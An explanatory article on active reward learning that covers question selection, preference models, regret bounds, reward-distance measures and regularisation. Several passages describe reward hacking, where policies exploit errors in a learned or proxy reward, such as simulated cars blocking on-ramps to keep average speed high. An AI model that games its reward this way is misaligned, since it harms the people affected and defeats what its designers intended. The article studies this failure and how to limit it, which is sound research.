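# Active reward learning: choosing questions to improve the policy or to make the reward model accurate

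## How a system learns a reward by asking questions

Active reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns what people want by asking them questions that it chooses itself. The system uses the answers to fit a *reward model*, an estimate of how good each situation is, and then trains its behaviour to score well on that estimate. Researchers have tried the approach on robot arms, simulated cars and video games, and language-model training relies on similar reward models. People have limited time to answer, so much of the research is about how to choose the next question.

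### States, policies and returns

This section uses terms from reinforcement learning, the study of how machines learn behaviour from rewards. A *state* is the situation at one moment, such as where a robot is and what is around it. An *action* is something the system can do in a state, and it leads to another state, sometimes partly by chance. The *reward* is a number that measures how good a state is, though some authors define it for a state and an action together. A *policy* is a rule for which action to take in each state, or how often to take each one. Following a policy produces a *trajectory*, a sequence of states and actions.

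The *return* of a policy is the total reward that it collects in expectation. Most authors discount later rewards: a reward that arrives t steps from the start counts γᵗ times its value, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, write the same total as a sum over states instead of a sum over time. Let f(s) be the *visitation frequency* of state s, meaning how often the policy visits s, with each visit discounted in the same way. The return of policy π is then

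G(π) = Σₛ f(s) · r(s)

Suppose a robot starts in a hall and can move to a kitchen or a study, with γ = 0.5. If it goes to the kitchen and stays there, it visits the hall once, and its discounted kitchen visits add up to 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1. If the reward is 1 in the hall, 4 in the kitchen and 3 in the study, this policy has a return of 1 + 4 = 5. Going to the study and staying there has a return of 1 + 3 = 4.

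A policy's *regret* is the true return of the best policy minus the true return of that policy. The kitchen policy is the best one here, so the study policy has a regret of 1. Researchers can calculate regret only when they know the true reward, which is one reason so many experiments use simulated people whose answers follow a reward the experimenters wrote.

Visitation frequencies depend on the policy and on how the environment responds to actions, while rewards depend on what the person wants. Lindner and colleagues assume that the system can easily try out actions, and Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that it knows everything about the environment except the reward. Under either assumption, the system can obtain the frequencies with little effort and needs a person only to learn the rewards.

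### Why people answer questions instead of writing the reward

In conventional reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward as a formula. This is straightforward for a game with a score but much harder for a household robot or a car in busy traffic. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) uses the robot and the car as examples, and also describes cases in which a written formula went wrong. Some agents collected intermediate rewards and never reached the goal, and others left a game early to avoid negative rewards. People can often see that such behaviour is wrong even if they could not have written a better formula, and a learned reward relies on that ability.

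People's answers are an imperfect substitute for a correct reward formula. Kaufmann and colleagues review evidence that the framing and order of questions can change the preferences people express, and that people who judge language-model text tend to favour assertiveness over factual accuracy.

Human feedback is also scarce. A person could score every action as it happens, but training would have to wait for each score, and people find it hard to score consistently. Easier questions yield less information. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, point out that a choice between two options carries at most one bit, and that asking someone thousands of such questions is often impractical. People's attention is limited as well as their time. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, describe a user who teaches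 a robot to carry a mug of coffee. The user's demonstrations show clearly how to treat the laptop on the table but give little information about how close the mug may come to a person.

### The learning loop

The system starts with a probability distribution over possible reward functions, called its belief. In a simple problem, the distribution covers a few weights, one for each feature of the task, such as the distance to a hot stove. A neural network has too many parameters for an exact distribution, so researchers often train several networks separately and use their disagreement to measure uncertainty. Zhou and Biyik instead keep a distribution over a small subspace of one network's parameters.

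The system next needs a list of candidate *queries*, where a query is one question to the person. An *acquisition function* gives each candidate a score, and the system asks the question with the highest score. Since nobody has answered yet, the score is usually an average over the possible answers, weighted by how likely the current belief makes them. When the real answer arrives, the system updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

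p(r | answer) ∝ p(answer | r) · p(r)

After each answer, the system raises the probability of the reward functions that made that answer likely and lowers the probability of the rest. It then rescores the candidate questions and asks another, until it reaches its question limit. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) derives a different stopping rule. The system subtracts from each question's expected information a penalty for asking it, and stops when the result is negative for every remaining question.

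Finally, the system averages over its belief to get a mean reward for each state, and trains a policy on those means. Because a return is a weighted sum of rewards, a policy's return on the mean rewards equals its expected return over all the reward functions in the belief. The policy that scores highest on the mean rewards therefore has the highest expected return given the answers so far. It can still do badly if the true reward function is one that the belief gives a low probability. For safety-critical uses, Bajgar and colleagues set a stricter target, a policy whose return is within a chosen margin of the best one with high probability.

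Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) introduced the deep-learning version of this loop in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They used neural networks for both the policy and the reward model, and they trained the policy, collected comparisons and refitted the reward model at the same time. Contractors compared video clips one or two seconds long, took 3 to 5 seconds per answer on average, and gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

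### What the system can ask

The person can rate a single state, rate a whole trajectory, compare two of either, or demonstrate what to do. Lindner and colleagues fit all but the last into one scheme, in which the answer y is a weighted sum of rewards plus random noise:

y = c₁·r(s₁) + c₂·r(s₂) + … + noise

A rating of one state depends only on that state's reward. A rating of a trajectory adds up the rewards of its states, each with weight 1. A comparison gives weight +1 to the states on one side and −1 to those on the other. If the belief and the noise are both Gaussian (bell-shaped), the belief stays Gaussian after every answer, and the system can calculate the update exactly. A yes-or-no comparison fits this scheme only approximately.

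These formats place different demands on people. Ratings of single steps are the easiest to learn from, according to Kaufmann and colleagues, but tedious to give. A rating of a long trajectory covers more behaviour but doesn't show which part earned the score. Any rating also requires the person to use the same scale from one question to the next. Comparisons remove that burden because the person only has to judge the options against each other. They have become the most common format, even though each answer conveys little information.

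To learn from a comparison, the system needs a model of how people choose. Almost everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If R(A) and R(B) are the returns of trajectories A and B, the probability that the person prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

If two trajectories have equal returns, the person is predicted to choose either with probability 0.5. The probability of choosing the better one rises to 0.73 when the returns differ by 1 and to 0.95 when they differ by 3, so the model predicts frequent mistakes when the returns are close and few when they are far apart. Many authors multiply the returns by a constant β, which is large for a reliable person and small for an erratic one. The formula uses only the difference between the returns, so comparisons cannot reveal the absolute level of the reward. Adding 10 to the return of every trajectory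 would leave all the predictions unchanged. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents the same formula, with responses in place of trajectories, as the standard basis for language-model reward models.

In a demonstration, the system picks a starting state and the person carries on from there. Bajgar and colleagues note that driving for a while in a simulator can be more natural than labeling unrelated snapshots. They model the demonstrator as choosing each action with a probability that rises exponentially with the best return still available after it, so serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones. One demonstration usually conveys more information than one comparison, but it requires somebody who can do the task. Systems can also combine formats. Merker and colleagues begin with demonstrations, detect which features the person taught poorly, and then use comparisons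 to ask about those features.

### Measuring what an answer is worth

Most of the acquisition functions in this literature build on *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. If a quantity X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, because an observer can mostly guess the result, and a coin with two heads has none. The *information gain* of a query q about X is the expected fall in entropy once the person has answered:

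I(X; q) = H(X) − E[H(X | answer to q)]

In the example of the robot in the hall, suppose the system does not know whether the kitchen is worth 4 and the study 3, or the other way round, and considers the two equally likely. Its belief has an entropy of 1 bit. It asks the person to compare a trajectory to the kitchen with one to the study. The returns differ by 1, so the person picks the better trajectory with probability 0.73. Either answer moves the belief from 50:50 to 73:27 in favour of the chosen room. This lowers the entropy to 0.84 bits, so the query gains 0.16 bits. If the returns differed by 3, the same question would gain 0.72 bits. Comparing the kitchen trajectory with itself would gain nothing. If the person picks the kitchen, the mean rewards become 3.73 for the kitchen and 3.27 for the study, and the trained policy goes to the kitchen.

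Bıyık and colleagues rewrite information gain about the reward as the system's uncertainty about the answer, minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the true reward. The second term measures how hard the question is for the person, so harder questions score lower. In their example, a robot must learn how fast to reach for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely at the outset. A choice between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second divides the possibilities in half, but hardly anyone could answer it. An older criterion, volume removal, tends to select such questions because it scores them by how much of the hypothesis space an answer is expected to eliminate. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question comparing two identical trajectories achieves the highest possible volume removal score.

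Choosing questions well can reduce the number of answers a system needs. In the simulated human–robot experiments of *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), random questions needed an estimated 958 answers to bring the error in predicted preferences down to 10%. Questions with high mutual information, also called information gain, needed 563, and a method called boundary lookahead needed 413. Kaufmann and colleagues find that uncertainty-based selection often beats random selection, but that random selection has performed about as well in some studies. They consider the choice of acquisition function an open problem.

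### Two aims for one score

The formula for information gain leaves X open, and researchers disagree about what it should be. X can be the reward itself, which makes the acquisition function *reward-focused*. Such a function is meant to achieve a small *reward error*, the distance between the reward model and the true reward averaged over a stated set of states. X can also be the identity of the best policy, or a quantity relevant to it, such as the difference between the returns of two policies. These choices make the function *policy-focused*, meaning that it is meant to achieve a small regret. Criteria that use regret directly are also policy-focused.

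Bajgar and colleagues provide one acquisition function for improving the policy and another for making the reward model accurate, and they base the choice between them on what the user needs. A scientist who studies the motives of mice in a maze or the preferences of drivers wants to learn the reward itself, while an engineer who wants a machine to perform a task is interested in the policy. Lindner and colleagues address the engineer's case and argue that the questions that most improve the policy may differ from those that evenly reduce uncertainty about the reward.

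The same learning method can serve either aim. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) pairs one method of learning from demonstrations with two acquisition functions, used separately, one focused on the reward and the other on the risk of high regret. Both clearly beat random questions in Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, so that comparison does not settle which aim is the better guide. With unlimited answers the choice would matter little, because a fully accurate reward model would give policy training the right target. The dispute is about whether the acquisition function should reduce error in the reward model or in the policy when the answers will run out long before that point.

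## Why a smaller reward error need not give a better policy

An error in the reward model causes regret only if it changes which policy the system trains. Some large errors don't change the policy, while an error so rare that it barely affects the model's average error can make the policy much worse. This is because a policy's return weights each state's reward by how often that policy visits the state.

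### How reward error becomes regret

Let r(s) be the true reward of state s and r̂(s) the reward model's estimate of it. Let π* be the best policy under the true reward and π̂ the policy that the system trains, with visitation frequencies f*(s) and f̂(s). Assume that training works perfectly, so that no policy has a higher return on the reward model than π̂. The regret of π̂ is then the sum of two parts:

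regret = Σₛ (f*(s) − f̂(s)) · r̂(s) + Σₛ (f*(s) − f̂(s)) · (r(s) − r̂(s))

The first part is the return of π* minus the return of π̂, both calculated with the reward model. It cannot be positive, because π̂ has the highest return on that model. Dropping it leaves an upper limit on the regret:

regret ≤ Σₛ (f*(s) − f̂(s)) · (r(s) − r̂(s))

The limit rises when the model underrates states that the best policy visits more often than the trained one, or overrates states that the trained policy visits more often. If the two policies visit a state equally often, its error drops out. (If training stops short of the model's best policy, the shortfall adds to the limit.)

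Suppose now that the model is wrong by at most e in any state. The visitation frequencies of every policy add up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), so the differences between two policies' frequencies, ignoring signs, add up to at most 2/(1 − γ). This gives a simpler and looser limit:

regret ≤ 2e / (1 − γ)

A small worst-case error therefore guarantees a small regret. With γ = 0.99, the regret is at most 200e, but total returns grow with the same factor 1/(1 − γ), so the loss per step is still at most 2e.

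Suppose again that the robot is in the hall, with γ = 0.5, a kitchen worth 4 and a study worth 3. If the model rates the kitchen at 3.4 and the study at 3.6, the worst-case error is 0.6, and the robot goes to the study, for a regret of 1. The state-by-state limit is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. The looser limit is 2.4, twice as large, because it doesn't account for both policies visiting the hall equally often. If the worst-case error were below 0.5, the model would still rate the kitchen higher and the regret would be zero.

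### Errors that do no harm

Suppose the model rates the hall at 100 instead of 1. Both policies visit the hall once, so both returns rise by 99 and the robot makes the same choice. An error in a state that no policy can reach also leaves the choice unchanged, because that state's visitation frequency is always zero.

Adding a constant c to every reward raises every return by c/(1 − γ). This does not change the ranking of policies, so it matters little that comparisons cannot reveal the absolute level of the reward. But if the agent can end an episode early, policies differ in how long they collect the constant, and a large enough constant can change which policy is best. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes the ranking.

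A less obvious case is *potential-based shaping*, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. In the robot's house, suppose Φ is 10 for the kitchen and 0 elsewhere. Moving from the hall into the kitchen now earns an extra 0.5 · 10 − 0 = 5. Every later step in the kitchen loses 5, because 0.5 · 10 − 10 = −5. After discounting, these losses add up to 5 · (0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 5, which cancels the bonus. The reward model is wrong by 5 on every move the robot makes into or within the kitchen, but the return of going there is exactly right. In general, shaping changes the return of a trajectory by −Φ of its starting state, whatever the policy does.

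Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, build on a 1999 theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell that adding any term other than a shaping term to the reward changes the best policies for at least one combination of reward function and environment. When the environment is fixed, the best policies also stay the same if reward is redistributed among an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's expected reward. For example, if an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, the reward for one outcome can be raised by 1 and the other lowered by 1. Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, cite a proof that two reward functions rank all policies in an environment identically only if they differ by no more than shaping, positive scaling and this kind of redistribution.

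An ordinary distance between reward functions, such as the sum of squared differences, does not reflect any of this. Skalse and colleagues point out that it can be misleadingly large or small. Multiplying a reward function by a thousand moves it very far from the original without changing how it ranks policies. If all the rewards are tiny, reversing their signs barely moves the function but reverses the ranking.

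### A robot that collects food

Lindner and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two aims with a robot that collects food for a person and can take only four steps. Two routes could be the best. Both collect the cherry and miss the pear, but one collects the apple and the other collects the corn. The numbers below are adapted from their example.

Suppose the robot must choose one of the two routes, and rewards are not discounted. It starts with independent Gaussian beliefs about the four foods, all with mean 0. The variance is 4 for the cherry and 1 for each of the others, so the expected squared error summed over the foods is 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 7. The robot can ask the person to rate two foods, and each rating has noise with variance 0.25.

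A rating reduces a variance of v to 0.25v / (v + 0.25). The cherry's variance falls from 4 to 0.24, and any other food's falls from 1 to 0.2. If the robot asks about the cherry and the pear, the summed error drops to 0.24 + 0.2 + 1 + 1, or about 2.4. If it asks about the apple and the corn, the error drops only to 4 + 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 5.4.

The regret depends only on the apple and the corn. The larger of two independent Gaussian quantities with mean 0 has an expected value of √(w / 2π), where w is the variance of their difference. The difference between the true values of the apple and the corn has variance 2, so a robot that knew both would earn √(2 / 2π) = 0.56 on average from the better one, in addition to the value of the cherry. A robot that knows nothing about either earns 0 on average from its choice between them, so its expected regret is 0.56, and ratings of the cherry and the pear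 do not change it.

After rating the apple and the corn, the robot takes the route with the higher estimate. Each estimate has a variance of 0.8, which is the part of the original variance that the rating removed, so their difference has a variance of 1.6. The chosen food is worth √(1.6 / 2π) = 0.50 on average, and the expected regret falls to 0.06.

| Foods the person rates | Summed squared error | Expected regret |
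|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 | 0.56 |
| Cherry and pear | 2.4 | 0.56 |
| Cherry and apple | 2.4 | 0.21 |
| Apple and corn | 5.4 | 0.06 |
| All four | 0.8 | 0.06 |

Rating the cherry and the apple produces the same reward error as rating the cherry and the pear, but well under half the regret. A system that chooses questions only to reduce the error would start with the cherry, whose reward is the most uncertain, and then have no basis for choosing the apple over the pear. Rating all four foods gives by far the most accurate model, but the robot does no better than it does with two well-chosen questions.

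The example deliberately favours policy-focused questions, since the robot already knows which two routes are worth considering. But Lindner and colleagues saw a similar pattern in simulated driving and swimming tasks. Their policy-focused method found better policies without necessarily learning a more accurate reward overall.

### When a small average error hides a serious mistake

The food example has a large reward error and a small regret, but the reverse is more dangerous. Suppose a language model answers a single prompt, and the reward model learns from responses that the language model already tends to produce. One bad response makes up 0.1% of this data. Its true reward is −4, but the reward model overrates it by 10. The reward model is correct about every other response, the best of which has a reward of 1.

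The mean error over the data is 0.001 · 10 = 0.01. But the reward model gives the bad response a score of 6, higher than any other, so a policy that maximises the score always produces it and has a regret of 5. A second reward model that is off by 0.2 on every response, too high on some and too low on others, has a mean error of 0.2, twenty times that of the first. A policy that maximises its score has a regret of at most 0.4, because with a single step the regret is at most 2e, and here e is 0.2.

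The direction of the error also matters. If the model had underrated the same response by 10, the policy would have avoided it and lost nothing. Maximising the model's score favours responses that it overrates, so the model's errors on the trained policy's responses are not representative of its errors overall.

Checking the model on held-out data offers little protection. A test set of 1,000 random responses has a 37% chance of missing the bad one, and if the set contains it once, the mean error is 0.01. Skalse and colleagues argue more generally that a test set can only show that a reward model is accurate on the data's own distribution, and that optimising the reward necessarily changes the distribution.

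This failure can persist even as the data grows. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study rewards that are a weighted sum of known features, with answers that follow the Bradley-Terry model. They fit the weights by maximum likelihood, the usual method, which picks the weights that make the observed answers most probable. They measure the error in the weights by how much it affects the comparisons in the data, and show that this error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. But they also construct a four-action problem in which the policy that maximises the learned reward has an expected regret of at least 0.1 for every n above 1.

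Their remedy is *pessimism*. The system finds the reward functions consistent with the answers, scores each policy by its lowest return under any of them, and picks the policy with the highest score. An action that appears rarely in the data has a wide range of possible rewards, so a policy that chooses it scores badly. In the same four-action problem, the regret of the pessimistic policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The guarantee depends on coverage, which means the comparisons must be informative about the best policy's actions, but not necessarily about all the bad alternatives.

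Zhu and colleagues also derive a reward-focused rule for choosing questions, which is to compare the two actions whose difference in features is covered worst by the earlier comparisons. Pessimism steers the policy away from actions with little data, whereas asking about those actions can establish whether they are good.

### What regularisation changes

The method for finding the pessimistic policy does not carry over directly to neural networks. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the *regularisation* penalties already common in language-model training have a similar effect. These penalties lower the policy's score when the policy moves away from the model that training started from. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, work out how much protection such a penalty can provide.

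A *proxy* is the reward that the system optimises, whether learned or written by a designer. The *base policy* is the starting point, such as a typical human driver or a language model before reward training. A reasonable proxy has a positive correlation ρ with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy.

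To measure how far a policy has moved, Laidlaw and colleagues use the χ² (chi-squared) divergence. Take the ratio of the trained policy's visitation frequency to the base policy's for each state and action, average this ratio over the trained policy's own visits, and subtract 1. They prove that

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²))

Each gain is the increase in average reward per step over the base policy, measured in standard deviations of the same reward under the base policy. The theorem requires the trained policy to do only things the base policy sometimes does.

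Suppose the correlation is 0.9 and the proxy rewards of the base policy's responses follow a bell curve. A policy that samples only from the better-scoring half of those responses has a χ² divergence of 1. Its proxy gain is 0.80 and the penalty term is 0.44, so the true gain is at least 0.40 standard deviations. A policy that always gives one response with a probability of 0.001 under the base policy has a χ² divergence of 1/0.001 − 1 = 999, and the theorem guarantees an improvement only if the proxy gain exceeds 13.8 standard deviations. A high average correlation is therefore enough to justify a modest change in the policy, but it gives almost no assurance about a policy that concentrates on rare responses.

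In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) derive a tighter limit by finding the worst reward function that still has the stated correlation with the proxy. Their formula raises the guaranteed gain in the half-sampling example from 0.40 to 0.46. They also show that the condition about new behaviour is necessary because the correlation does not restrict the true reward where the base policy never goes, so the true reward can be arbitrarily bad there.

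Language-model training normally uses a different penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio instead of the ratio. It grows slowly as responses become rarer. If the policy always gives a response that had a probability of one in a thousand, the KL divergence is 6.9, and for one in a million it is 13.8. The square root of the χ² divergence, which appears in the theorem, rises from 32 to 1,000 between the same two cases.

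Laidlaw and colleagues tested both penalties in five simulated settings. In one, a few autonomous cars regulate traffic, and the proxy is average speed. Under normal human driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. Cars trained on speed alone learned to block the on-ramps, which kept the highway fast but left other drivers stuck. The true reward, in thousands, fell from −2.28 for the base policy to −57.38. Training with the χ² penalty on visitation frequencies instead gave −1.15, fairly close to the −0.93 of a policy trained on the true reward.

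The language-model test used a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one in place of human judgement. Without a penalty, the true score fell from 16.37 to 9.16. It rose to 16.81 with the KL penalty and 16.94 with the χ² penalty, so the choice between the two mattered far less than having a penalty at all.

In tasks with many steps, the penalty's effect also depends on whether it compares the policies' actions or their visitation frequencies. A policy that gives a diabetic patient slightly less insulin at each step is close to the base policy in its actions, but over time it pushes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. In that simulation, training with penalties on the difference in actions did not improve on the base policy, while training with penalties on the difference in visitation frequencies did. For a chatbot that gives one response per prompt, the two kinds of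 penalty are the same.

These results probably overstate somewhat how well regularisation works, because Laidlaw and colleagues report the penalty strength that did best for each method under the true reward, which a designer cannot see. The theorem gives a recommended strength, but calculating it requires the correlation with the true reward. A strong penalty also keeps the policy away from the best response if the base policy almost never gives it, just as it keeps the policy away from the bad response in the earlier example.

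### Distances that track regret

Average error is a poor guide to regret partly because it counts harmless differences, so researchers have designed distances between reward functions that exclude them. Gleave and colleagues proposed the first, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It converts each reward function to a standard form in which potential-based shaping cancels out, then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen distribution of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for reward functions that differ only by shaping, a constant or a positive scale, and 1 for exact opposites.

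Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret of a policy that is optimal for the learned reward is at most

16 · K · ‖R‖ · (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ)

Here ‖R‖ measures the overall size of the true rewards, and K measures coverage. K must be large enough that, at every time step, the probability of any transition under either optimal policy is at most K times its probability in the chosen distribution. If the trained policy always gives a response that has probability 0.001 in that distribution, K must be at least 1,000. So EPIC removes the harmless differences but does not solve the coverage problem. A uniform distribution over all transitions leaves none out, but the guarantee is weak because K can be as high as 4,096 with 32 states and 4 actions.

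Skalse and colleagues object to the way this limit measures regret. If all policies earn nearly the same return, a loss can be small relative to the size of the rewards and still cover most of the gap between the best and worst possible returns. They instead divide the loss by this gap, and prove that EPIC gives no upper limit on regret measured this way. Their family of distances, STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), removes shaping and redistribution between possible outcomes, rescales the rewards and measures the remaining difference.

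STARC distances give both an upper and a lower bound on worst-case regret. If the learned reward ranks one policy at least as high as another, the true loss from switching to it, as a share of the range of returns, is at most a constant times the distance. For some such pair, the loss is at least another constant times the distance. A distance of zero therefore means that the learned reward ranks all policies correctly. The proofs assume a finite number of states and actions. Unlike EPIC's distance, STARC distances depend on how the environment responds to actions.

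In a test on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, EPIC had a correlation of 0.78 with regret, compared with 0.86 for a STARC distance otherwise calculated the same way. Using sums of absolute values instead of sums of squares, both to rescale the rewards and to measure the distance between them, raised the STARC correlation to 0.87. Estimates are less reliable in continuous environments. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues compared the true reward with a shaped copy of it. The distance should have been 0 but the estimate was 0.90, although the estimates put all four reward functions they tried in the expected order.

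Both distances require a true reward to compare with, so they are mainly useful in benchmarks. STARC is also stricter than necessary for someone who wants only one good policy. Suppose the robot's house also has a garage with a reward of 0, and the reward model swaps the rewards of the garage and the study. The model then ranks going to the garage above going to the study, so the STARC distance is above zero. The trained robot still goes to the kitchen, and its regret is zero as long as the kitchen is open.

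## The case for learning the whole reward

If the kitchen closes, the robot whose reward model swaps the rewards of the study and the garage goes to the garage and misses the study's reward of 3. Zero regret in one house is therefore weak evidence about how the robot will do in another. Reward-focused criteria aim for a model that is accurate in every room, so that it stays useful when the best policy changes.

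### From volume removal to information gain

Sadigh and colleagues used *volume removal* in 2017 to choose which trajectories a person should compare, and other robotics researchers took it up. Think of the belief as a total mass of 1, spread over the possible reward functions. When the person gives answer a, Bayes' rule multiplies the mass on each reward function r by P(a | r), the probability of that answer if r is the true reward. Before the system rescales the belief, the remaining mass is p(a), the probability that it assigned to the answer in advance. The answer has removed the other 1 − p(a). Averaging over the possible answers gives the score:

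volume removed = Σₐ p(a) · (1 − p(a)) = 1 − Σₐ p(a)²

A question with two options gets the highest possible volume removal score, 0.5, whenever the system assigns each answer a probability of 0.5. This can happen because the person's preference is unknown or because the person has no preference between the options, and volume removal scores both cases the same. The robot in the hall gains 0.16 or 0.72 bits from comparing the kitchen with the study, depending on how much their returns differ, and nothing from comparing two identical trajectories. All three questions score 0.5.

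Volume removal still worked reasonably well in practice. Bıyık and colleagues explain that the optimisation is difficult, so the search usually stops at a locally best question, which can be more useful than the globally best one. This is not reliable, and Lindner and colleagues found that volume removal often got stuck in their tests. Letting people answer "about equal" helps, because a pair of identical trajectories then no longer has the top score. But in four simulated tasks, including driving and tossing an object into a basket, information gain learned the reward weights faster than volume removal with or without that option, and it takes about as much computation.

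Bıyık and colleagues also tested both criteria on people, 15 in the simulated tasks and 12 with a real robot arm. Each participant answered 30 questions, half from each criterion, in random order. Participants found the information-gain questions easier. In the driving and tossing tasks, they then compared trajectories optimised for each learned reward, and significantly preferred the one based on information gain. This preference is evidence of better behaviour as well as a better model, although both criteria were reward-focused.

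Information gain about the reward also comes with a guarantee for choosing questions one at a time. Finding the best sequence of questions is intractable in general. Bıyık and colleagues prove that, for a finite list of candidate questions, choosing the most informative question at each step obtains at least 63% of the information in the best sequence of the same length. Asking three times as many questions obtains at least 95% of that amount. The proof depends on diminishing returns, meaning that a question never yields more information about the reward if it is asked later.

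A second question can provide more information about the difference between two returns than the first did. In the food example, rating either the apple or the corn provides 0.37 bits about the difference between the two routes' returns, and then rating the other food provides 0.79 bits. A system that looks only one question ahead can therefore undervalue the first rating.

### Asking where the answer is most uncertain

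If the belief is Gaussian and each answer y is a weighted sum of rewards plus Gaussian noise, information gain reduces to a simple rule. A Gaussian quantity with variance v has an entropy of ½ log₂(2πe·v). Before the person answers, the system's uncertainty about y has variance Var(y), which includes the noise. If the system knew the true reward, only the noise would remain, with variance σ². Subtracting one entropy from the other gives

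information gain = ½ log₂(Var(y) / σ²)

As Lindner and colleagues point out, the noise has the same variance for every question, so the system should ask the question whose answer it is most uncertain about. In the food example, it asks about the cherry first, because a rating of the cherry provides 2.04 bits of information and a rating of any other food provides 1.16. A second rating of the cherry would provide only 0.48 bits, so the system then asks about another food.

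Statisticians arrived at closely related rules through the theory of experimental design. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, and let the vector z hold the differences in features between the two options of a comparison. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, describe the two standard criteria. *D-optimal design* minimises the volume of the confidence region for the weights, and *G-optimal design* minimises the largest variance of any predicted comparison. If λ(z) is the share of questions spent on comparison z, and A = Σ λ(z) · zzᵀ, then

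D-optimal: choose λ to maximise det A

G-optimal: choose λ to minimise the largest value of zᵀA⁻¹z

Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that the two criteria lead to the same optimal design when every answer has equal noise. Their connection with information gain is clearest when the system asks one question at a time. Let A now be the sum of zzᵀ over the questions already asked. One more question multiplies the determinant of A by 1 + zᵀA⁻¹z, so the best next question for D-optimality is the one with the largest zᵀA⁻¹z. That quantity is the variance of the predicted answer, apart from the scale of the noise, and the Gaussian information-gain rule picks the same question.

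The rule of asking the question with the least predictable answer fails when some questions, such as comparisons of two nearly equal trajectories, are noisier than others. Like volume removal, it then favors questions the person is unsure how to answer. The full form of information gain avoids this by subtracting the person's own uncertainty.

Zhou and Biyik compared information gain with two common alternatives for training neural-network reward models. *Entropy* means asking the question whose answer is least predictable, and *disagreement* means asking the question on which reward models sampled from the belief differ most in their predicted answers. They used 12 simulated tasks in walking, manipulation and maze navigation, with 60 questions each. Simulated people answered the questions and were wrong about 5–15% of the time. Zhou and Biyik repeated the comparison with five methods of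 representing uncertainty in the reward model, including ensembles and the subspace method they propose.

Information gain did best overall, followed by disagreement and then entropy. It was the only criterion that at least roughly matched random selection for all five methods. It clearly beat random selection for three of them. Its advantage was small and not statistically significant for the subspace method (p = 0.077), and it had no advantage for the method based on dropout, which switches off random parts of a network.

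These results measure how well a reward model predicts held-out comparisons. Zhou and Biyik also trained policies on the learned rewards. Policies from all the active methods performed about equally well, even though some of the reward models predicted comparisons much better than others. The policies matched or fell slightly short of those trained on the true reward. They learned from a fixed set of recorded trajectories, which may have limited how much errors in the reward could affect them.

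### What an accurate reward model is good for

A reward-focused system can score a question without training a policy. In Zhou and Biyik's experiments, a run of the subspace method took 12.1 minutes when it selected 60 questions by information gain from a pool of 150,000, and 9.9 minutes when it selected them at random. The policy-focused method of Lindner and colleagues took about 40 hours in two simulated robot tasks, compared with 2 to 3 hours for the reward-focused alternatives. Training the candidate policies only once, at the start, cut the time to 10 to 20 hours but produced worse policies. Lindner and colleagues recommend their method when reducing the number of answers matters more than reducing computation, as it often does when experts provide the answers.

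Relying on trained policies to choose questions also carries a risk. If training fails to find a good policy, that policy never becomes a candidate, and the system may not ask the questions that would reveal its value. A reward-focused criterion doesn't have this risk.

People can also inspect a reward model. If it is a weighted sum of named features, a designer can see, for example, that it rewards driving close to other cars, and correct it before training a policy. Policy-focused questions leave gaps in such a model. A robot that has asked only about the apple and the corn still rates the pear at 0, and the rating alone doesn't show whether the person is indifferent to pears or the robot never asked. Inspection helps less with a neural network, whose individual weights have no obvious meaning. Potential-based shaping also makes inspection harder, because a shaped reward function can look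 wrong in many states and still produce the right policy.

The most important argument is that a learned reward can be reused in new environments. Ng and Russell argued in 2000 that a reward function is a more robust description of desired behaviour than a policy. A robot that knows the reward can plan a new route when somebody moves the furniture, whereas one that has memorised a route fails. This favours learning a reward over copying a policy, but policy-focused questions also produce a reward model. The argument therefore supports reward-focused questions only if the new environment depends on rewards that the policy-focused questions left out. Lindner and colleagues concede that their method, which assumes a single environment, might not be the best way to learn a reward model that generalises.

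### Ranking the responses below the best

Zhao and Jun raise a different objection to regret, which applies even if the environment stays the same. Suppose a language model can give three responses to a prompt, A, B and C, in order from best to worst. A reward model that puts A first leads to zero regret even if it ranks C above B. Zhao and Jun argue that a reward model should get the whole order right.

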